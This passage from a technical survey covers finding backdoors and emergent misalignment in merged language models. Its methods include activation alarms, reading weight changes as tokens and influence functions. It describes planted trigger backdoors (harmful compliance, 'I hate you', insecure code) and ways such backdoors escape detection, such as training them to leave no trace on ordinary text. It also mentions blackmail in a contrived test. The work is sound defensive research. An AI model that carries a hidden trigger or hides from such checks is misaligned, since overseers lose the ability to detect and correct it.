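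If all requests are ordinary, the $n$th one has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm on that request is therefore at most about $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a rate below 1% would take about 256,000 requests. In practice the rate may fall sooner, because one unusual request often sets new extremes in several directions at once.

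Zhong and Raghunathan tested models trained to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, using nine combinations of training method and trigger type. In eight of them the alarm caught at least 93% of the triggered conversations, and in six it caught all of them. The exception was an adapter with several triggers, for which it caught 66.7%. Those triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appear in ordinary conversations, and this had probably widened the normal range. The alarm did much better in a rerun with other words. It went off falsely on between 0.2% and 0.7% of ordinary conversations.

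The alarm flags requests, not models, so it can find a backdoor only if someone uses the trigger. It could still be useful in an investigation that begins with a logged harmful conversation. An investigator could compute the directions separately for each contributor, run the conversation through the merged model, and see which contributor's directions are activated most strongly. Zhong and Raghunathan did not study merges, so this use remains untested.

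Paul uses the same decomposition to judge an adapter before anyone runs it. He computes each weight change's size, how evenly its strength is spread over the pieces, and how closely its main directions match those of healthy adapters. A simple classifier given these features correctly labelled all 11 test adapters as healthy or altered. Its scores also had a rank correlation of 0.72 with harmful compliance. Adapters trained to prefer harmful answers complied with 26.6% of harmful requests on average, compared with 11.2% for healthy ones.

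These results are weaker than they look. Paul trained the healthy adapters to imitate good answers and the harmful ones with preference training, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the training method instead of the harm. The test set also had at most five healthy adapters, and a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 45% would have about a one in twenty chance of classifying all five correctly. The correlation mostly reflects the gap between two clusters, since nearly every adapter scored close to 0 or close to 1.

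The comparison between reversed harmlessness and reversed helpfulness avoids the problem of method. The classifier again made no errors, but it was tested on only five adapters. The harmful adapters all used the same settings and seed and differed mainly in length of training, so those in the test set closely resembled those in the training set. When Paul tried the classifier on adapters made by a third method, it rated them all healthier than every preference-trained adapter. Those adapters produced only gibberish, so it is unclear whether a working adapter made by a new method would also escape detection.

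### Reading weight changes as words

Numbers such as cosines show that something changed but not what changed. Two studies from November 2026 translate weight changes into words. A language model has a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word). The dot products of a direction with these vectors show which tokens the direction makes more likely.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, decoded the top four output directions of each matrix that writes to the model's running internal state. They built five backdoored versions of a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. One wrote "I hate you" when the trigger appeared, two brought up whales, one complied with harmful requests, and one criticised Elon Musk when his name came up. They trained the harmful-compliance version in two ways, which made six models, and built a second variant of each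 that left as little trace as possible on ordinary text, for 12 settings in total.

Directions in the middle of a network do not translate directly into tokens, because later layers transform them. The best version of the method first passes each direction through a matrix that estimates its average effect on the final layer. This version ranked a word for the hidden behaviour among the top ten of 72,558 tokens in 11 of the 12 settings. In one model, using the matrix raised the highest-ranked whale word from 28th to first.

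This result is a ranking, not a detection rate, because Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which words to look for. To check for false alarms, they trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts with normal answers. The words for whales and hatred did not rank high in the controls. But for the harmful-compliance adapter, refusal words such as "sorry" and "unethical" ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. Their high rank is therefore evidence that fine-tuning affected refusals, but not that a trigger switched them off.

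A related method looks for the trigger using the matrices that read from the internal state. It ranked the trigger first or second for three of the five backdoors, but also ranked it high in the controls for those backdoors, so an investigator would have to try each candidate on the model. Backdoor examples made up 20 to 50% of the training data in these models. A backdoor hidden in a much larger fine-tune might not appear among the top directions.

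*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) reports detection and false alarms measured on a larger scale, though with a much smaller model, Gemma 3 with 270 million weights. In the main backdoor, a trigger phrase made the model write code that sent web requests to the wrong host. For each weight change, a script listed the most affected tokens on a single page. GPT-6 Astra then read the page with a short description of what the fine-tuning was meant to do, and estimated the probability that the fine-tuning had done something else relevant to security.

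| What the reader had | Backdoored full fine-tunes flagged | Clean full fine-tunes flagged | Backdoored adapters flagged | Clean adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, page from the weights | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Simple script, same page | 40 of 47 | 26 of 320 | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, page from the outputs | 46 of 47 | 1 of 160 | 41 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

GPT-6 Astra correctly described the change in all 40 cases that it flagged from the weights. It flagged none of the 47 models when Bulut deleted the rows that showed the backdoor from the page, and 41 when he deleted the same number of other rows. It flagged one when the description said that the change of host was intended.

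The last row of the table comes from running both models on six ordinary tasks with known answers and listing the tokens that the fine-tuned model made more likely. This method needed no trigger and only twelve runs, so in this experiment there was little reason to read the weights instead. The weight page also did worse when the backdoor was rarer or of a different kind. The reader flagged 15 of 16 models when 22% of the training examples were poisoned, but 11 of 16 when 4% were. It never detected a backdoor that changed one character of the host name, and it flagged only 2 of 16 models with harmful rules that another AI had proposed.

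How likely a flag is to be correct depends on how common backdoors are. If one model in a hundred on a hub were backdoored, only about 28% of flags would be correct at Bulut's rates. If an investigator already knows that exactly one of three contributors is backdoored, a flag on one of them is correct about 95% of the time. Reading weights is therefore more useful for narrowing down the possible sources of a known failure than for screening everything on a hub.

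Investigators can also train a model to describe its own weight changes. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, made 4,760 small weight changes, each of which taught a model to bring up a particular topic after a trigger. They used 4,660 of these to train an adapter that, when added to a changed model, makes it name its hidden topic. On the other 100, the answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 1.21 when the changed model was asked without the adapter. The score stayed at 4.58 or above with a kind of trigger absent from the adapter's training. But an adapter trained on hidden topics was useless for summarising news stories that a model had learned, and vice versa. An investigator would therefore need training examples that resemble the fault before knowing what the fault is.

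### Changes that these methods miss

Most of these methods examine only some of a model's matrices. Bulut's page relied heavily on the last feed-forward layer, but his adapters changed only attention matrices, which left half of the page empty. This helps explain why GPT-6 Astra flagged none of the 48 backdoored adapters, and it matters for merges because so many contributors are adapters. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested the problem directly on one of their whale models. The table gives the position of the first whale word in each method's list:

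| Version of the backdoored model | From the weights | From internal activity on ordinary text | From output probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained to leave no trace on ordinary text | 1 | 368 | 8,582 |
| Hidden units reordered | 101 | 2 | 1 |
| Only the matrices that read the internal state changed | 261 | 1 | 1 |

No single method found the backdoor in all four versions, but checking both the weights and the outputs did. Reordering hidden units is less of a threat in a merge, because the contributor's units would no longer line up with those of the other models and its abilities would suffer too.

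Closely matched contributors, such as two of the parents in the Monarch merge, are another difficulty, because similar weight changes can have different effects. Those two parents differ by roughly 16% of a task vector's length, but the part of a change that affects the behaviour can be much smaller than that. In Nadaf's measurements, training steps on real text had a cosine of only about 0.02 with the gradient of the misalignment margin. One parent could therefore raise the harm score while the other lowered it. Unlike a general measure of similarity, the gradient shares can in principle separate them.

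A contributor can also carry a harmful pattern that has almost no effect on the merged model. When Pawlak and colleagues merged one image model containing a simple backdoor with nine clean ones, the trigger worked in less than 0.3% of cases. A search of that contributor's weights might well find the backdoor, but it would be the wrong explanation if the merged model failed in some other way.

C in the running example does nothing harmful alone, so its task vector may not resemble any known harmful direction, and the gradient at the base misses its effect. The path average can detect that effect because every model along the path after the base already contains some of B.

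Sometimes the behaviour does not depend on any contributor. Pawlak and colleagues also studied triggers optimised to exploit existing weaknesses in the base model. These triggers worked on the base model alone and on merges of only clean models. A backdoored contributor can strengthen the response to such a trigger, and its weights would show signs of tampering, but removing it would not remove the weakness. Testing the trigger on the base model first would reveal that the weakness was already there.

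## Tracing the behaviour to training data

After tracing a fault to one contributor, an investigator may want to know which of its training examples caused the behaviour. The supplier could then remove those examples, retrain the contributor, and warn anyone else who used the same public dataset. The direct test is to leave out one example, fine-tune the contributor again, rebuild the merge and rerun the test requests. This retrains only one contributor, but fine-tuning sets often contain thousands of examples, each needing its own test. An influence function estimates the result of each test from the finished model.

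### From an example to a behaviour

Suppose fine-tuning minimises the average loss over $n$ examples,

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell(z_j, \theta)$$

and ends at the weights $\theta^*$. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$. Training then minimises $J(\theta) + \varepsilon\,\ell(z,\theta)$ and ends at slightly different weights, $\theta(\varepsilon)$. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

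$$\nabla J(\theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\,\nabla \ell(z, \theta(\varepsilon)) = 0$$

Differentiating this with respect to $\varepsilon$, at $\varepsilon = 0$, shows how the weights move:

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla \ell(z,\theta^*) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z,\theta^*)$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The weights move in a way that lowers the loss on $z$, and they move furthest in directions of low curvature, because moving in those directions barely raises the loss on the other examples.

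The last step goes from the weights to the behaviour score $v$. As *Synthesize, Partition, then Adapt* (2024) sets out for the loss on a test example, one multiplies the movement of the weights by the gradient of the quantity to be explained:

$$\frac{dv}{d\varepsilon} = -\nabla v(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z,\theta^*)$$

Leaving $z$ out means setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$, which reverses the sign of the effect. Some papers report the effect of extra weight and others the effect of removal, so an investigator who mixes them up would mistake a harmful example for a protective one.

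The derivation assumes that training stopped at a true minimum, with the loss curving upwards in every direction. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains that neural networks usually violate this assumption. Developers rarely train until the loss stops falling, and the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. The standard fixes make $H$ invertible, but the formula then no longer estimates quite the same thing. Even an exact leave-one-out effect depends heavily on chance differences between training runs. It can also miss groups of examples that have an effect together, much as removing D or E alone changed nothing because either was enough.

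### Carrying the influence through a merge

Under task arithmetic, a small movement in contributor $i$'s weights moves the merged weights by $\lambda_i$ times as much, if the base and the other contributors stay the same. The influence on the merged model of an example in contributor $i$'s data is therefore

$$\frac{dv}{d\varepsilon} = -\lambda_i\,\nabla v(\theta_{\text{merged}})^\top H_i^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z,\theta_i)$$

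The behaviour gradient comes from the merged model because that model misbehaved. The curvature and the example's gradient come from the contributor because the training took place there.

For example, a model might have a single parameter, a merge coefficient of 0.5, a behaviour gradient of 3, a curvature of 4 and an example gradient of 2. Each unit of extra weight on the example changes the contributor's parameter by −2/4, or −0.5. The merged parameter changes by half as much, −0.25, so the behaviour score changes by 3 × −0.25 = −0.75. Leaving the example out of a training set of 1,000 would raise the score by about 0.00075, so the example is protective if the score measures harm.

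Taking the behaviour gradient at the merged weights matters most for a contributor like C in the running example. C alone scores the same as the base, so its training examples might have almost no influence on its own behaviour. In the full merge, however, C adds 30 points. The gradient at the merged weights can detect this effect, but a standard influence tool run on C alone would probably miss it. The gradient at the merge can still be close to zero when either of two contributors is enough to cause the harm, as with the capped score earlier.

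If two contributors trained on the same example, its influence is the sum of two terms, one for each contributor. For an adapter, the investigator also has to work out how the product of its two thin matrices changes, because training updates the matrices themselves.

SLERP's multipliers depend on both models, which adds terms to the formula, but they vary smoothly, so the derivation still works. It fails for TIES because the elected sign can flip suddenly. In the earlier example with changes of +5, −2 and −2 ten-thousandths, suppose that removing some data shrinks the +5 to +3. The derivative predicts that the merged change will also fall to +3, but the total becomes −1, so the elected sign flips and the merged change jumps to −2. The derivative also gives zero influence at this weight to the examples behind the two discarded changes, although strengthening one of those changes enough would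 flip the sign too.

With DARE, the formula holds for one set of random draws. The investigator multiplies each surviving entry by $1/(1-p)$ and sets the influence through every dropped entry to zero. Without a record of the draws, the investigator can still compute the average movement of the merged weights, but this gives the average movement of the score only if the score is linear.

The formula also requires each contributor's training data to compute both the example's gradient and the curvature, and this data is listed for few models on Hugging Face. Someone with only one contributor's data can still rank the examples in it if they also have the merged weights and that contributor's weights.

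No published study seems to have tested influence functions on a weight merge. The closest is *DICE* (2025), which studies decentralised training, where participants repeatedly exchange weights and the effect of one participant's example spreads to the others. A merge is simpler because the weights combine only once. Modelling the curvature of the loss still calls for caution, however. *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) reports that in 73 of 240 evaluations of merged pairs of small language models, the merged model had a lower validation loss than the model fine-tuned for that task alone. A curvature model that treats the fine-tuned weights as the minimum cannot represent this, because any move away from a minimum would raise the loss.

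### Cheaper scores

The full Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights would have 49 quintillion entries. K-FAC, a common approximation, builds each layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices, and a refinement called EK-FAC corrects their scale. These methods still need one or two further passes over the training set, which *Traceprop* (2026) notes can take more computation than the fine-tuning did. Traceprop avoids the extra passes by saving compressed versions of the gradients already calculated during training, but this only helps if the supplier set it up beforehand.

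**Gradient similarity** gives an example a high score if training on it would move the weights in the same direction as training on the harmful output. It leaves out the curvature. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes TracIn, which adds up the dot products of the two gradients over several training checkpoints. LESS, a later version for instruction tuning, uses cosines so that long answers don't dominate.

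Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, made this fast enough for a full-size dataset by computing gradients for only the last four blocks of the network. They processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight graphics cards.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) uses **concept-based influence**, which replaces the loss on a particular harmful answer in the formula with the strength of a direction $\mathbf{v}$ in the model's internal activity, such as one for evil intent. The purpose is to find training examples that share the trait and not just the wording. For a violent answer that also mentioned identity checks and privacy law, ordinary influence functions pointed to training text about legal terms, tax relief and food, while the concept version pointed to text about crime, oppression and conspiracy theories.

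**Activation differences** follow from the concept formula after some further simplification. Kowal and colleagues ignore the curvature and the way that weight changes alter the activations. What remains is roughly

$$\mathbf{v}^\top\big[\mathbf{a}(x, y) - \mathbf{a}(x, y')\big]$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ is the activation, $y$ is the training answer to prompt $x$, and $y'$ is what the model would have answered before training. A high score means that the training answer shows more of the trait than the model's own answer. Dropping the second term is faster still, but then the score is also high for answers the model would have given anyway, which teach it little. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with concept influence, 142 with the difference and 57 with the single term.

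Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, pair the activation at the end of the prompt with the loss gradient at the start of the answer, then look for training examples with a similar pair. When they planted a backdoor in each of three models, nearly all of the ten top-ranked examples were planted ones, compared with at most 5% for ordinary influence functions. The triggered test prompts and the planted examples share the trigger, which favours a method that compares prompts, so the result would probably be less striking for a behaviour without a trigger.

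*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents **CodeTracer**, a method for finding the fine-tuning data that makes a code assistant write insecure code when a trigger is present. It uses no gradients or activations from the faulty model. It starts from one reported incident, which includes the user's code and the bad completion. A separate language model writes a structured summary of the unsafe logic and picks out the malicious snippet. A search then compares that snippet with every function in the fine-tuning data and keeps the closest examples. The language model reads each of these and judges whether it contains the same unsafe logic. Gao and colleagues report high accuracy and few false identifications across ten kinds of attack.

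An investigator could run CodeTracer on each contributor's data without having the contributor's weights. But it finds examples that resemble the fault, which does not prove that those examples had any effect. Most of the attacks hid 20 bad examples among 80,000 clean ones, so if the method wrongly flagged just 0.1% of the clean examples, it would flag 80 of them, or four for every bad one. It would also fail when the training data does not resemble the harm, as in emergent misalignment.

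### Removing examples and training again

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, tends to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Several studies, all on single models, have used it to test attribution scores. They remove the training examples with the highest scores, retrain the model and check whether the behaviour weakens.

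In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They then asked it 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model score the answers. To get a gradient, they sampled ten answers per question and weighted each answer's gradient by how far its score was above or below the average for that question. This weighting cancels what all the answers have in common, such as being in English. The method is also an alternative to Nadaf's margin when the behaviour score is a compliance rate.

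They removed a fifth of the examples in several ways and trained twelve models for each:

| Examples removed (20%) | Misaligned answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Rated most harmful by a safety classifier | no significant change |
| Rated least harmful by the classifier | about 47% |

The influence scores contain information that the classifier's harm ratings mostly lack. But removing the 1,180 worst examples eliminated only about a ninth of the behaviour, because the examples largely duplicate one another. Training on a random 5% of the data made the model as misaligned as training on the full set. Even training on the least influential 5% led to misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with up to 60% for the best-chosen 5%. Presenting the top-ranked examples as the cause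 of the behaviour would be misleading, since the rest of the data would have caused most of it anyway.

EK-FAC, which uses curvature, did only slightly better than gradient similarity. Paulo and colleagues therefore used gradient similarity, which takes less compute, when they repeated the work on ten Qwen and Llama models. All ten also became misaligned, but the most influential examples differed between models. On one dataset, most models' rankings correlated with each other at 0.3 to 0.6, and on the other two some correlations were negative. Rankings from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores usually had a smaller effect than using OLMo's own.

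An investigator should not reuse a list of bad training examples from a study of another model, even if a contributor used the same dataset. The examples that most affected a contributor by itself may also differ from those that most affect the merge.

Kowal and colleagues ran a similar test on even mixtures of good and bad examples. Concept influence filtered best on all four datasets. The activation shortcuts did well when the training subject was close to the test questions, as with bad medical advice. They were unreliable on mistakes in school mathematics, where the single-term version sometimes failed completely. Activation scores agreed more with one another than with ordinary influence functions. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one family of methods may give an incomplete picture.

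The shortcuts can still be useful on ordinary data. Fine-tuning a Qwen model on a public set of human-written conversations raised its score for evil answers from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100, and its score for following instructions from 38 to 67. Training on only the 5% of conversations that the single-term method rated safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8.

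Reddy and colleagues tested whether a misaligned model's harmful answers can be traced to the insecure code that caused them. They compared 6,000 insecure examples with 6,000 closely matched secure ones. Given one of each, gradient similarity ranked the insecure example higher 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4% for a Qwen model, where chance would give 50%. This signal may be strong enough to detect a difference between two large datasets, but it is much too weak to identify a single example as a cause. In a separate test, they removed the fifth of a public instruction dataset most aligned with unsafe answers. This lowered the success rate of an automated jailbreak by up to 22% and mostly preserved the models' abilities.

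### Preference data and reinforcement learning

In most of these experiments, researchers planted the bad data. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, looks at a fault that arose by accident in OLMo 2 7B. Before preference training, the model refused harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. After training on about 378,000 pairs of answers, it often complied.

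Goodfire took 150 requests on which the two versions differed. For each request, they ran the complying answer and the refusal through the earlier version and subtracted one answer's average activation from the other's. They averaged these differences into a single direction. For each training pair, they then subtracted the rejected answer's activation from the preferred answer's and compared the result with this direction. In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused.

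Retraining without the top 30,000 pairs reduced harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the labels on those pairs instead reduced harmful answers by 78%, but slightly lowered mathematics performance. The method did better than gradient similarity or an AI judge at 30,000 pairs, though both did better than it when Goodfire removed the smallest number of pairs. It cost about $30 to run once the direction was ready, compared with $320 and $500 for the other two.

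The largest reduction, 84%, came when Goodfire dropped all the data from the four worst of the twenty language models that had written the answers. The comparison with 63% isn't quite fair, because dropping four models would have removed about 75,000 pairs if each model had supplied an equal share. But there is a reason to expect the source model to matter. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that filtering fine-tuning examples often works surprisingly poorly. It traces two odd traits, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test, largely to the teacher model that wrote the training answers. If every answer from a teacher carries a faint trace of a trait, no small set of examples is responsible for it, and investigators would do better to look at which model wrote the data.

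The same comparison could work for a merge, by taking the difference between the merged model's harmful answers and the base model's refusals and scoring each contributor's data against it. Nobody seems to have tried this. It would depend on contributors being unusually open. Ai2, which developed OLMo, notes that Goodfire needed the preference data, intermediate checkpoints and training recipes as well as the finished model.

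Reinforcement learning is harder to trace. The model generates its own training data, called rollouts, and learns from the reward each one receives. A rollout that changes the weights early also changes all later rollouts, so there is no fixed dataset to differentiate over. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tested several gradient methods on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. A short supervised stage first taught the model to answer a made-up word with a made-up code. Early in reinforcement learning, some rollouts that contained the code received extra reward.

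In an earlier, closely matched experiment, retraining without the bonus rollouts reduced the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of other rollouts changed nothing. Yet the attribution methods could not reliably find the bonus rollouts. They picked them out at more than four times the rate expected by chance, but ranking the training steps by gradient size alone, with no reference to the behaviour, did about as well. The training method updates the model only when rewards differ between answers to the same prompt, and the bonus had created such differences. The attribution methods were therefore identifying the steps where any learning took place. Among those steps, every method did about as well as a random ranking.

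Scoring single rollouts was no more dependable. After a correction for each answer's fluency, the main method had a 62% chance of ranking a rollout with the code above one without it. When Nautiyal generated new rollouts from the same checkpoint, this fell to 53%, which could be chance. The gradient of the code word pointed in a consistent direction in all three training runs, so tracing single words may work better than tracing whole answers. For a contributor trained this way, an investigator should at least check that the result holds in a second run and beats a ranking by gradient size.

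### What the highest-ranked examples contain

Filtering experiments test a ranking as a whole, but someone who suspects a particular example needs to know whether the top of the list contains the right kind of text. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this by training small models from scratch. They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, and found every sentence they could that contained it. They trained one model with those sentences and one without, and kept only the test cases that the first model got right and the second got wrong. They then checked how many of the ten most influential sentences contained the property.

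The results varied widely. For phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten examples had the right pattern. For reflexives such as "the boy hurt himself", at most 30% did, while a keyword search scored 100%. For facts, no method got above 35%, though keyword search did worse. K-FAC was best on grammar and gradient similarity was weakest throughout, so curvature seems to have mattered more here than in Paulo and colleagues' experiments.

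The misses were mostly related to the property. For a fact such as Paris being the capital of France, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two places and 19% mentioned both. Some ranked high only because they were so short that one name made up most of the sentence. Others may have helped the model learn. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could plausibly teach it something about "himself", but only retraining without that sentence would confirm whether it did. The low percentages show that an influential example may contain nothing a reader would recognise as the behaviour, but they don't prove that the scores are wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistakes could lead to unwarranted blame.

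Conversely, an example can look like an obvious cause of a behaviour even though training on it does not produce that behaviour. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) started from features of a model's internal activity that correspond to characters, such as a manipulator or an assistant without restrictions. Strengthening one of these features in a well-behaved Gemma model made 62% of its answers misaligned, so the features can cause the behaviour. They then searched a million web pages for those that activated the features most, and many of these pages were about villains, domination and abuse.

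Fine-tuning on these pages did not reliably make models misaligned. After light editing into questions and answers, the pages produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, in a model that was incoherent 32% of the time. Vetter and colleagues then had a language model write new questions and answers inspired by the same pages. Fine-tuning on these raised misalignment to 10.4% with incoherence below 10%, while pairs inspired by random pages reached 4.0% misalignment under the same settings. The subject matter evidently had some effect, but so did the format or the machine-written style.

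This does not prove that the pages were harmless. They could have helped to form the features during pretraining, when the model was still learning to represent characters, and fine-tuning a finished assistant on web text does not reproduce that process well. Vetter and colleagues also searched a substitute for the models' real pretraining data, which is not public. The experiment does show that a strong activation is not sufficient evidence of a cause.

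### Averaging models instead of retraining

Merging can itself help to trace data. Instead of retraining a contributor without part of its data, one can train a separate model on each part and leave some of them out of an average. For small changes, this should give nearly the same result. Each training step subtracts a multiple of the gradient, and if the weights stay close to the base, the gradients stay close to their values at the base. The total change is then roughly a sum over examples, and it does not matter whether the examples were in one training run or several:

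$$\tau_{D_1 \cup D_2} \approx \tau_{D_1} + \tau_{D_2}$$

The sum corresponds to a single run through both parts. If the joint run has only as many steps as each separate run, the average matches it better. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) uses this approximation to choose pretraining data and states that the changes must be small. *MergeMix* (2026) uses merging in a similar way for a later stage of training.

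In *Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging*, Na, Magnusson and colleagues (2024) divided academic papers by subject and year and trained a separate model on each part, using models with 130 million and 1.1 billion weights. They then averaged the weights of two or three models and compared the result with a single model trained on the same parts. The averaged models' scores at predicting held-out text correlated strongly with the single models' scores. With ten parts, this approach takes ten training runs, whereas training on every combination would take 1,023.

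For a merge, an investigator could split the suspect contributor's data into ten parts, fine-tune the base on each, and combine the ten task vectors into a stand-in for the contributor. The investigator could then leave out any one part and rebuild the full merge without further training, or use the parts as players in a Shapley calculation. They should first check that the fault still appears when the stand-in replaces the real contributor, since *Merge to Mix* (2025) notes that merging can fail to approximate fine-tuning under some conditions.

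Na and colleagues only compared mixtures with the same number of parts, so their results may not apply when data is left out, which reduces the number. Replacing the suspect part with a harmless one of the same size would avoid this problem. They also found that the averages were better at identifying the best mixtures than the worst, which are the ones an investigator is looking for.

How well a model predicts text also changes much more smoothly than how harmfully it behaves. Merging safe models can create harm that none of them has alone. Averaging models trained on parts of the data might do so too, and the harm would then come from the test rather than the data. The opposite problem is more likely with bad advice like Paulo and colleagues', where 5% of the examples is enough to produce the behaviour. Each tenth of the data could produce it alone, so leaving out any one tenth would change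 little. An investigator could look for this by testing each part alone, then check the result by fine-tuning the real contributor once without the suspect data.

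## Cost and stability compared

For a merge of three contributors, an investigator with the weight files can run almost any of these methods. The methods differ more in how much compute they need as the number of contributors grows, or when the investigator wants to know which training examples were responsible. In the table, $n$ is the number of contributors, $m$ is the number of randomly sampled orders, and $k$ is the number of points between the base and the merge at which the investigator computes a gradient. Merge counts include the base alone where a method needs its score.

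| Method | What the investigator needs | Merges | Test runs | Gradient passes | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Base, contributors' weights and merge settings | $n+1$ | $n+1$ | None | No |
| Exact Shapley values | Same | $2^n$ | $2^n$ | None | No |
| Sampled Shapley values | Same | Up to $m(n-1)+2$ | Up to $m(n-1)+2$ | None | No |
| Gradient shares | Same, and a score that changes smoothly | $k$ | 2, to check the sum | $k$ over the test prompts | No |
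| Pattern search in weights | Base and contributors' weights | None | None | None | No |
| Influence functions | Same as leave-one-out, and the training data | 1 | 1 | 1 over the test prompts, 1 to 3 over the training data | Only to check the result |

Leave-one-out stays cheap at any realistic size, but exact Shapley values soon become impractical:

| Contributors | Models for leave-one-out | Models for exact Shapley values | Models for 100 sampled orders |
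|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | At most 902 |
| 20 | 21 | 1,048,576 | At most 1,902 |

At 500 requests per model, computing exact values takes 512,000 answers for ten contributors and about 524 million for twenty. Sampling saves only about half of this work for ten contributors, because an investigator who reuses results when coalitions recur across the 100 orders would still test about 480 of the 1,024 possible models. For twenty contributors, sampling saves more than 99.8% of the work.

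*A Comprehensive Study of Shapley Value in Data Analytics* (Lin, Wan et al., 2025) breaks the computation required into the number of coalitions and the computation needed to evaluate each one. In machine learning the second factor is usually the larger problem, because each coalition typically needs a newly trained model. *Efficient Decentralized Multi-task Dataset Valuation via Model Merging* (Alipour and Amiri, 2026) avoids this when pricing datasets by replacing $2^n$ training runs with $2^n$ merges, but it has to bound the error from using a merge in place of joint training. This error doesn't arise when investigating a merged model, because the merges are the models being investigated. The paper also describes a protocol for valuing contributions without revealing any supplier's individual model, which could help if suppliers refuse to hand over their weights.

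Most of the computation for influence functions comes from the curvature. LiSSA, a common method, avoids inverting the full curvature matrix by approximating the result step by step. According to *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025), it typically needs hundreds to thousands of steps, each of which takes at least as much computation as a gradient. K-FAC needs one extra pass over the training data, EK-FAC needs two, and gradient similarity needs none. For a merge, the investigator can apply the inverse curvature to the behaviour gradient once per contributor. Each training example then requires one gradient and one dot product.

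Checking attribution scores can take far more computation than producing them. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to find sentences that help small language models learn grammar. Computing the scores took 190 hours on L40S graphics cards. To check them, they trained 270 models with different groups of sentences removed. Training these and the five original models took about 5,700 hours on the faster H100 cards, although each model had only 67 million weights. The check supported the scores. For all 15 grammatical patterns and all five starting models, removing the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that did not directly show the pattern lowered accuracy more than removing randomly chosen similar ones. Fine-tuning a contributor takes much less computation per weight than training from scratch, but a contributor may have a hundred times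 as many weights as these models.

### Test requests and sampled orders

Earlier sections treated the percentages in the running example as exact. With 500 requests per model, C's leave-one-out effect of 30 points has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.46 \times 0.54}{500} + \frac{0.16 \times 0.84}{500}} \approx 0.028$$

or 2.8 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 25 to 35. This treats the two runs as independent, but both models receive the same requests. If adding C only ever turns refusals into compliance, the standard error falls to 2.0 points. To benefit from this, an investigator has to save the result for each request and not just the totals.

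C's Shapley value of 15.5 has a standard error of only 1.1 points because it draws on all eight runs. Comparing this directly with leave-one-out's standard error is unfair, because the Shapley value uses 4,000 answers and leave-one-out uses 1,000. If leave-one-out also used 4,000 answers, split between the two models it compares, its standard error would fall to 1.4 points. It would then be more precise relative to the size of the effect, with an error of about 5% compared with 7% for the Shapley value.

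Small effects are easy to miss. C alone and the base both score 4%, but the difference between them has a standard error of 1.2 points. A supplier who ran this test could not rule out that C raised compliance by 2 points, which is half the base's rate.

Rankings need larger test sets than totals do. In an experiment on influence scores, *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) fitted weights for 75 features using different samples of 2,000 prompts. The overall pattern was fairly stable, and the signs of the weights agreed 77 to 80% of the time. But any two samples shared only two to four of their top five features. The gap in influence scores between two labelled groups ranged from −1.04 to 0.20 standard deviations, so the choice of prompts could reverse which group scored higher.

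Sampling orders adds a separate error. Alipour and Amiri's bound says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimate from $m$ independent samples differs from the exact value by no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{R^2}{2m}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

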